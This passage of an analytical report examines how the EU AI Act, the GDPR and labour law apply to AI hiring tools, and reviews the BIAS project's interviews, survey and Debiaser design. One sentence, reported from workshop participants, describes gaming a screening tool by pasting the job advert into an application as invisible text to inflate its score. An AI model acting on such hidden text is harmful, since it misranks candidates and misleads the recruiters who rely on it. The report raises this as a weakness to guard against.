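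For private employers, this proposal would therefore need new legislation or voluntary action. The GDPR's data protection impact assessment is a partial substitute. Under Article 35, companies must seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". Authorities could interpret that phrase more strictly without a new law.

Cost is the main argument against extending Article 27. A small firm that buys one tool to fill three vacancies knows little about how the tool works and may copy the provider's description of it into the assessment form, which is the box-ticking that Rigotti and colleagues want to avoid. The argument is weaker for a large employer that screens thousands of people a year, and providers could supply much of the technical information to all their customers.

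#### Co-determination

Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The employer must consult them or obtain their agreement only if other EU rules, national law or a collective agreement requires it.

Some countries go further. In Germany, a works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, must agree to the employer's guidelines for selecting new staff. Since 2021, the law has expressly covered guidelines that the employer uses AI to draw up. A works council in the warehouse could refuse guidelines that gave weight to the style of a cover letter for a job driving a forklift.

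Of the three proposals, only co-determination gives someone the power to say no. But works councils represent existing employees, whose interests can differ from those of outsiders and who may be happy with a tool that favours people like themselves. Many smaller companies also have no works council. An applicant might get more help from an equality body with access to the invitation rates than from a works council.

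### Redress and national labour law

In their 2024 article, Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga criticised the draft AI Act, worrying that it gave applicants no means of redress and might erode stronger national labour laws. The final text addresses both concerns, but the second more fully.

Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not give a job applicant a right to a ruling on her own case or to compensation.

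Article 86 gives her a right to have the employer explain the tool's role and the main elements of its decision. The right applies if the employer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affected her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even if a recruiter read all 300 applications and treated the score as one factor among several. The explanation would still not include the invitation rates for groups A and B.

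Equality bodies may have better access to that evidence. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can access the documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. For the cover letter tool, this would include the provider's account of possible discriminatory effects. But it might not include the results for this employer's own applicants, which are what a court would want to see.

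The Act therefore only partly addresses the worry about redress. An applicant can complain and ask for reasons, but to win compensation she still has to rely mainly on equality law or the GDPR. The postponement also weakens these new rights for now. Articles 85 and 86 are not postponed, but few duties apply to hiring tools until December 2027, which leaves applicants few breaches to complain about, and the right to an explanation depends on a classification that does not yet apply.

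The concern about labour law arose because the Act harmonises rules across the EU, and a company might have argued that member states could no longer set stricter ones. Article 2(11) now allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers where employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. Germany can therefore probably keep its rule on selection guidelines.

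It is somewhat uncertain whether Article 2(11) covers job applicants, because it refers to workers. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest that it does, since they cite the article in a passage on protecting people during hiring as well as employment. The article also concerns how employers use AI, so a country that wanted stricter rules on how providers design hiring tools would have a weaker case. It allows countries to provide better protection but does not require them to. Where workers' representatives have no say over hiring, the AI Act gives them a right to information, and any further rights depend on the national parliament.

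## Evidence from interviews, a survey and the design of a tool

The BIAS partners used interviews, a survey and design work to try to find out how employers use hiring tools and what applicants notice about them, which legal analysis cannot show.

### Interviews with personnel managers and developers

The partners held 70 short interviews, the minimum they had planned, with personnel managers and AI developers in Estonia, Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Rigotti, Puttick and colleagues reported in 2023 that most interviewees favoured AI for recruitment and selection but were warier of using it to manage staff. In Leiden University's *Friend or foe?*, Rigotti writes that they were cautious about its use in decisions on promotions, sanctions and dismissals.

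The AI Act treats both uses as high-risk, so the interviewees made a distinction that the law does not. This may be because a manager has to face an employee whom the software has marked down, but not a rejected applicant.

The interviewees had no shared idea of fairness, but they asked for human oversight and transparency. They also wanted action against bias, especially gender bias, and suggested quotas, diversity officers, guidelines and training as well as software like the Debiaser. The 2023 paper summarises these views in one paragraph without counts, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees favoured quotas.

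The interviewees also had a professional stake in these tools. Early responses to the workers' survey, which was still open at the time, were mostly negative about AI in the labour market.

### Who answered the survey

According to CORDIS, the project planned to survey a representative sample of at least 4,000 people from all 27 EU member states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The team reached that number, but the sample is not representative.

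*Transparency in the datafied workplace* (Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,317 valid responses from two groups. The team recruited 4,024 respondents in November 2023 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The other 293 had answered about six months earlier through a university research consortium. They were older and even better educated, so the team left them out of the main results.

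Neither group was a random sample. The researchers recruited more young and highly educated people, whom they expected to encounter AI more often. About 86% of the Prolific group were under 40, and 71.5% had at least a bachelor's degree. The article lists 24 countries of residence, compared with 31 in the plan, and some had fewer than ten respondents. The percentages therefore describe a young, educated group of online survey takers and can't be generalized to Europe's workers.

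The questionnaire had 36 questions and took about eight minutes. It mentioned examples such as LinkedIn but did not define AI, because the researchers wanted people's everyday understanding of the term. Two respondents who had used the same software could therefore disagree about whether they had encountered AI.

### What respondents remembered being told

One question asked whether anyone had informed respondents about the use of AI when they interacted with it. In the Prolific group, 45.7% said yes, 27.2% said no and 27.1% could not remember. Of the 1,837 who said yes, 71% had received the information only beforehand. They were much more likely to have heard why the AI was used than what they could do about it:

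| Information received | Share of those informed |
|---|---|
| Why the AI was used | 70.7% |
| How it would use their personal data | 60.5% |
| How the AI was used | 47.7% |
| That they could ask for clarification | 23.0% |
| That they could object to fully automated processing | 18.7% |

The last row represents fewer than one in ten of all respondents. When asked whether they could opt out of the AI, 36.5% of those who answered said yes, 20.6% said sometimes, 27.6% said no and the rest could not remember.

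Applicants seem to receive less information than employees. Of the respondents who remembered being informed, 86% had encountered AI only at work and 14% only in recruitment. The paper presents this as a difference in awareness, but it partly reflects the sample, because far more respondents had encountered AI only at work than only in recruitment. The published figures still imply a large gap, with roughly 54% of the workplace group and 22% of the recruitment group remembering that they had received information.

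These answers rely on memory. If an applicant answered "no", the employer may have told her nothing, which would probably breach the GDPR, or it may have put the information in a privacy notice that she never read. The answers also date from before the AI Act, so they cannot be used to judge how well its transparency duties work.

### What the systems asked about

Respondents also ticked which of 20 kinds of information an AI application had directly asked them for. They most often ticked age (67.2%), gender (47.3%) and education (44.5%). Fewer reported being asked about ethnic origin (14.8%), mental health (8.8%) or trade union membership (1.4%).

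According to the article's abstract, AI systems collect substantially more data in recruitment than at work, "particularly on sensitive topics". Leiden University's summary of the article, *New publication*, repeats this. The article's results support the claim about the amount of data, but not the one about sensitive topics.

The researchers divided the 20 items into ten sensitive topics and ten other topics, and counted how many of each a respondent had ticked. They analysed the counts with Poisson regression, which estimates the ratio by which an expected count changes with each characteristic. This analysis covered 3,294 people who had encountered AI either only in recruitment or only at work. The model predicts that a respondent would tick about 3.75 of the other topics in recruitment and 2.5 at work, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. It predicts about one sensitive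 topic in both settings.

Even that figure is too high, because the sensitive list is based on Article 9 of the GDPR but includes gender, which Article 9 does not cover. Gender accounts for almost half of the sensitive items respondents ticked. Without it, the average falls from 1.03 to about 0.56.

The article's other main finding is that people who considered themselves part of a minority reported more questions. This was the most consistent demographic predictor, but the differences are small and uncertain. In recruitment, these respondents reported about 10% more of the other topics, or less than half a topic. On sensitive topics, there was no clear difference in recruitment, but at work the estimates add up to about a third more, or roughly a third of a topic. The coefficients behind the 10% and most of the workplace difference are statistically significant only at p < 0.1, not at the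 usual p < 0.05.

Leiden's summary describes this predictor as "belonging to a socially marginalised group", but the survey measured whether people saw themselves as a minority. The survey recorded race separately, and being non-white had no clear effect.

Rigotti and colleagues consider two explanations. The systems may ask minority applicants more questions, or they may ask everyone the same questions, which some people notice and remember better. An applicant who fears losing a job over her health will probably remember a question about it. The researchers find the second explanation more plausible, partly because asking different groups different questions could breach equality law. That is a weak reason, since hiring tools can break the law. Minority respondents may instead have applied for different jobs and encountered different systems, which the survey did not identify.

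Respondents cannot know everything a system collects. A tool can infer personality from a video without the applicant answering any questions about it, and applicants cannot report that software screened their CVs if they never learn of it. The survey also cannot show whether employers discriminated, because that would require comparing results for similar applicants, such as the invitation rates of 30% and 12% in the warehouse example.

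### Would better transparency help?

Rigotti and colleagues conclude that employers can meet their formal duties to inform people and still leave them unable to question a decision. They argue that disclosure is least effective for the people who most need it, because a notice helps only those who can understand it and are free to act on it, and applicants who depend on the employer's goodwill are often not free to act. They also doubt that the GDPR's right to object works in practice, because so few respondents had heard of it.

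They propose that designers work with applicants, workers, trade unions and employers to build transparency into a system from the start, and that this process continue over time. People should get a clear explanation of which data the system uses, how it draws conclusions from them and when a human steps in. This information should still be available in writing, but a conversation would also let people ask questions. The authors also want workers and applicants to learn more about AI, but don't want responsibility shifted onto them. They cite the AI Act's duty on staff training, which the Omnibus relaxed two months after the article appeared.

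The survey supports their criticism better than their remedy. Many people did not remember getting useful information, but the survey did not test whether those who received better explanations were more able to challenge a decision.

Dubal (2025), in *Data Laws at Work*, doubts that transparency can do much for workers. She examined lawsuits in which drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR to obtain information about pay and dismissals. The drivers won important judgments but could not use what they learned to systematically reduce the harm.

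Dubal gives two reasons. Data protection law treats workers as independent people who can give or refuse consent, but employment law places them under the employer's authority. Software can also harm workers in ways that existing law does not forbid, for example by varying their pay based on how it compares them with colleagues. Knowing about such a practice does not help workers if it is legal. She therefore wants legislators to ban harmful practices instead of just requiring companies to disclose them.

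Her first reason applies to hiring too, where consent is just as doubtful. Her second is less convincing in hiring, at least for discrimination, because equality law already prohibits it. Disclosure could give rejected applicants the evidence they need if it covered invitation rates by group, but the notices that survey respondents described contained no such information.

### Designing for fairness

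In *Shifting Paradigms*, Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues (2025) object to the usual way of making hiring software fairer. Developers take an existing model that ranks candidates, choose a fairness metric, such as the difference between groups' selection rates, and adjust the model until the metric improves. They never have to explain why that metric represents fairness, and recruiters still get a ranking they cannot understand or question. The researchers accept that metrics can reveal unfairness, but not that a good score proves a tool is fair.

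It also questions the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If accuracy means reproducing past hiring decisions, a fairer model may be less accurate simply because those decisions were unfair. A different definition of a suitable candidate could reduce the conflict.

The paper's alternative is value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed. Designers first work out which values are at stake and what people mean by them. They then ask the people affected about their experiences and needs, and look for technical methods that support those values.

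For the second step, the partners held workshops. At the first one in Leiden, in July 2023, personnel specialists, developers, researchers, workers and civil society organisations looked for bias in an invented job advertisement. They then wrote a cover letter for a fictitious candidate from several minorities, and discussed what in the letter and CV might trigger prejudice, according to Leiden University (2023). At the second, in August, participants discussed procedural fairness and took the roles of recruiters and developers to imagine the Debiaser, according to Leiden University's *eLaw hosts second co-creation workshop of the BIAS project*.

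The project planned to involve at least 490 participants across the partner countries. CORDIS confirms that the partners held two rounds of workshops but does not give the attendance.

According to Puttick and colleagues, workshop participants tried mock tools that ranked candidates, explained the rankings and warned of possible bias. They pointed out that a candidate could paste the job advertisement into an application in invisible text to get a higher score, and that the software could misread a CV and reject the applicant. Participants also worried that a model would keep excluding the same unusual candidates, whereas several recruiters might make up for one another's prejudices.

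These warnings are useful, and the design addresses at least the one about unusual candidates. But the paper does not trace each feature to a particular workshop, so it is hard to know what the designers would have done without the workshops.

### How the Debiaser works

One of the Debiaser's two parts uses case-based reasoning, which judges a new application by comparing it with past ones. Its database contains earlier candidates and recruiters' decisions about them. The designers asked personnel staff at an industry partner which characteristics mattered for a job and how much, and weighted them accordingly.

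To compare two candidates, the software scores their similarity on each characteristic, multiplies each score by that characteristic's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a forklift licence has a weight of 0.6 and experience has a weight of 0.4. If both candidates have a licence (similarity 1) but their experience is half alike (similarity 0.5), their overall similarity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

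The software then finds the ten or so most similar past candidates and combines the decisions about them, giving more weight to the closest matches. It places the new candidate on a shortlist, on a longlist or in a negative category. The designers chose these rough groups because they do not think one precise ranking can represent suitability.

The software also calculates how certain each result is. If even the closest past candidates are quite different from the applicant, certainty is low, and a recruiter can take a closer look instead of relying on a rejection. Recruiters can add new cases to improve later results. About ten similar cases may be enough, while a machine learning model might need thousands.

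The tool still learns from past decisions that may have been unfair, a serious weakness that the paper acknowledges. The tool leaves out protected characteristics, but some of the features that personnel staff rated highly, including university, district and employment status, could act as proxies for them. The certainty score does not solve this, because if an employer has rejected many qualified women with similar careers, the tool may reject another with high certainty.

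Recruiters choose the characteristics and weights here, which also conflicts somewhat with Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga's 2024 argument that the applicant's idea of fairness should come first.

The other part of the Debiaser analyses language. Its developers are working on ways to flag or hide wording in an application that might trigger prejudice, and to suggest alternatives. They also train models to predict protected characteristics from the data a hiring tool uses. If such a model can predict applicants' gender better than chance, the data contains proxies for gender, even if nobody entered their gender.

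*The BIAS Detection Framework* is a related set of open-source tests for stereotypes in word embeddings and language models. One test compares how closely words for men and women are associated with career and family. If the men's words are on average 0.05 closer to career than to family, and the women's words are 0.03 closer to family, the gap is 0.08. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation across all these words, say 0.05, gives an effect size of 1.6. An effect size of zero would mean no difference. The software then regroups the words to calculate how often a gap that large would arise by chance.

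Another test has a language model fill in the blank in a sentence such as "___ is a programmer" and measures how much the word "programmer" raises the probability of "he". Such sentences are harder to construct in languages with more complex grammar, so the developers started with simple word pairs.

These tests could help a developer choose between language models, but a stereotype in a model does not show how a hiring tool built on it will treat applicants. According to the framework's paper, other researchers have questioned whether common methods of removing such bias work.

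Puttick and colleagues would eventually like to combine several models that present candidates in different ways, so that recruiters can discuss the differences. They call this agonistic machine learning, because it keeps conflicting views visible instead of settling on one ranking. They also suggest adding some randomness, so that the same people are not always excluded. That might help unusual candidates, but applicants want everyone to go through the same process. A recruiter with several rankings could also pick the one that suits her.

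### Assessment and testing

Leiden planned to go through the ALTAI questionnaire with the tool's developers during design and use, and to publish what they learned. The questionnaire covers topics such as human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. In May 2025, Leiden University (2025) described the project's interviews and other research as a foundation for this assessment. Neither CORDIS's summary of the preliminary report nor *Shifting Paradigms* includes the assessment's findings. Even a good result would come from people assessing a project they were involved in, so it would not be independent evidence that the tool treats applicants fairly.

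There is also no published evidence that the partners have tested the Debiaser on real hiring decisions. The case-based part uses an industry partner's past candidate data, but Puttick and colleagues do not report how well it performs or how its results differ between groups. Abouzeid, Kurpicz-Briki and Datta describe their results as preliminary in *The Technical Setup of the BIAS Project* (2025).

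A basic test would give the tool and a group of recruiters the same applications, compare whom they selected from each protected group, and separately check whether those candidates were qualified. Crowdhelix called the recruitment platform a proof of concept when it announced the June 2026 demonstration, and Leiden University used the same term for the project's tool that month.
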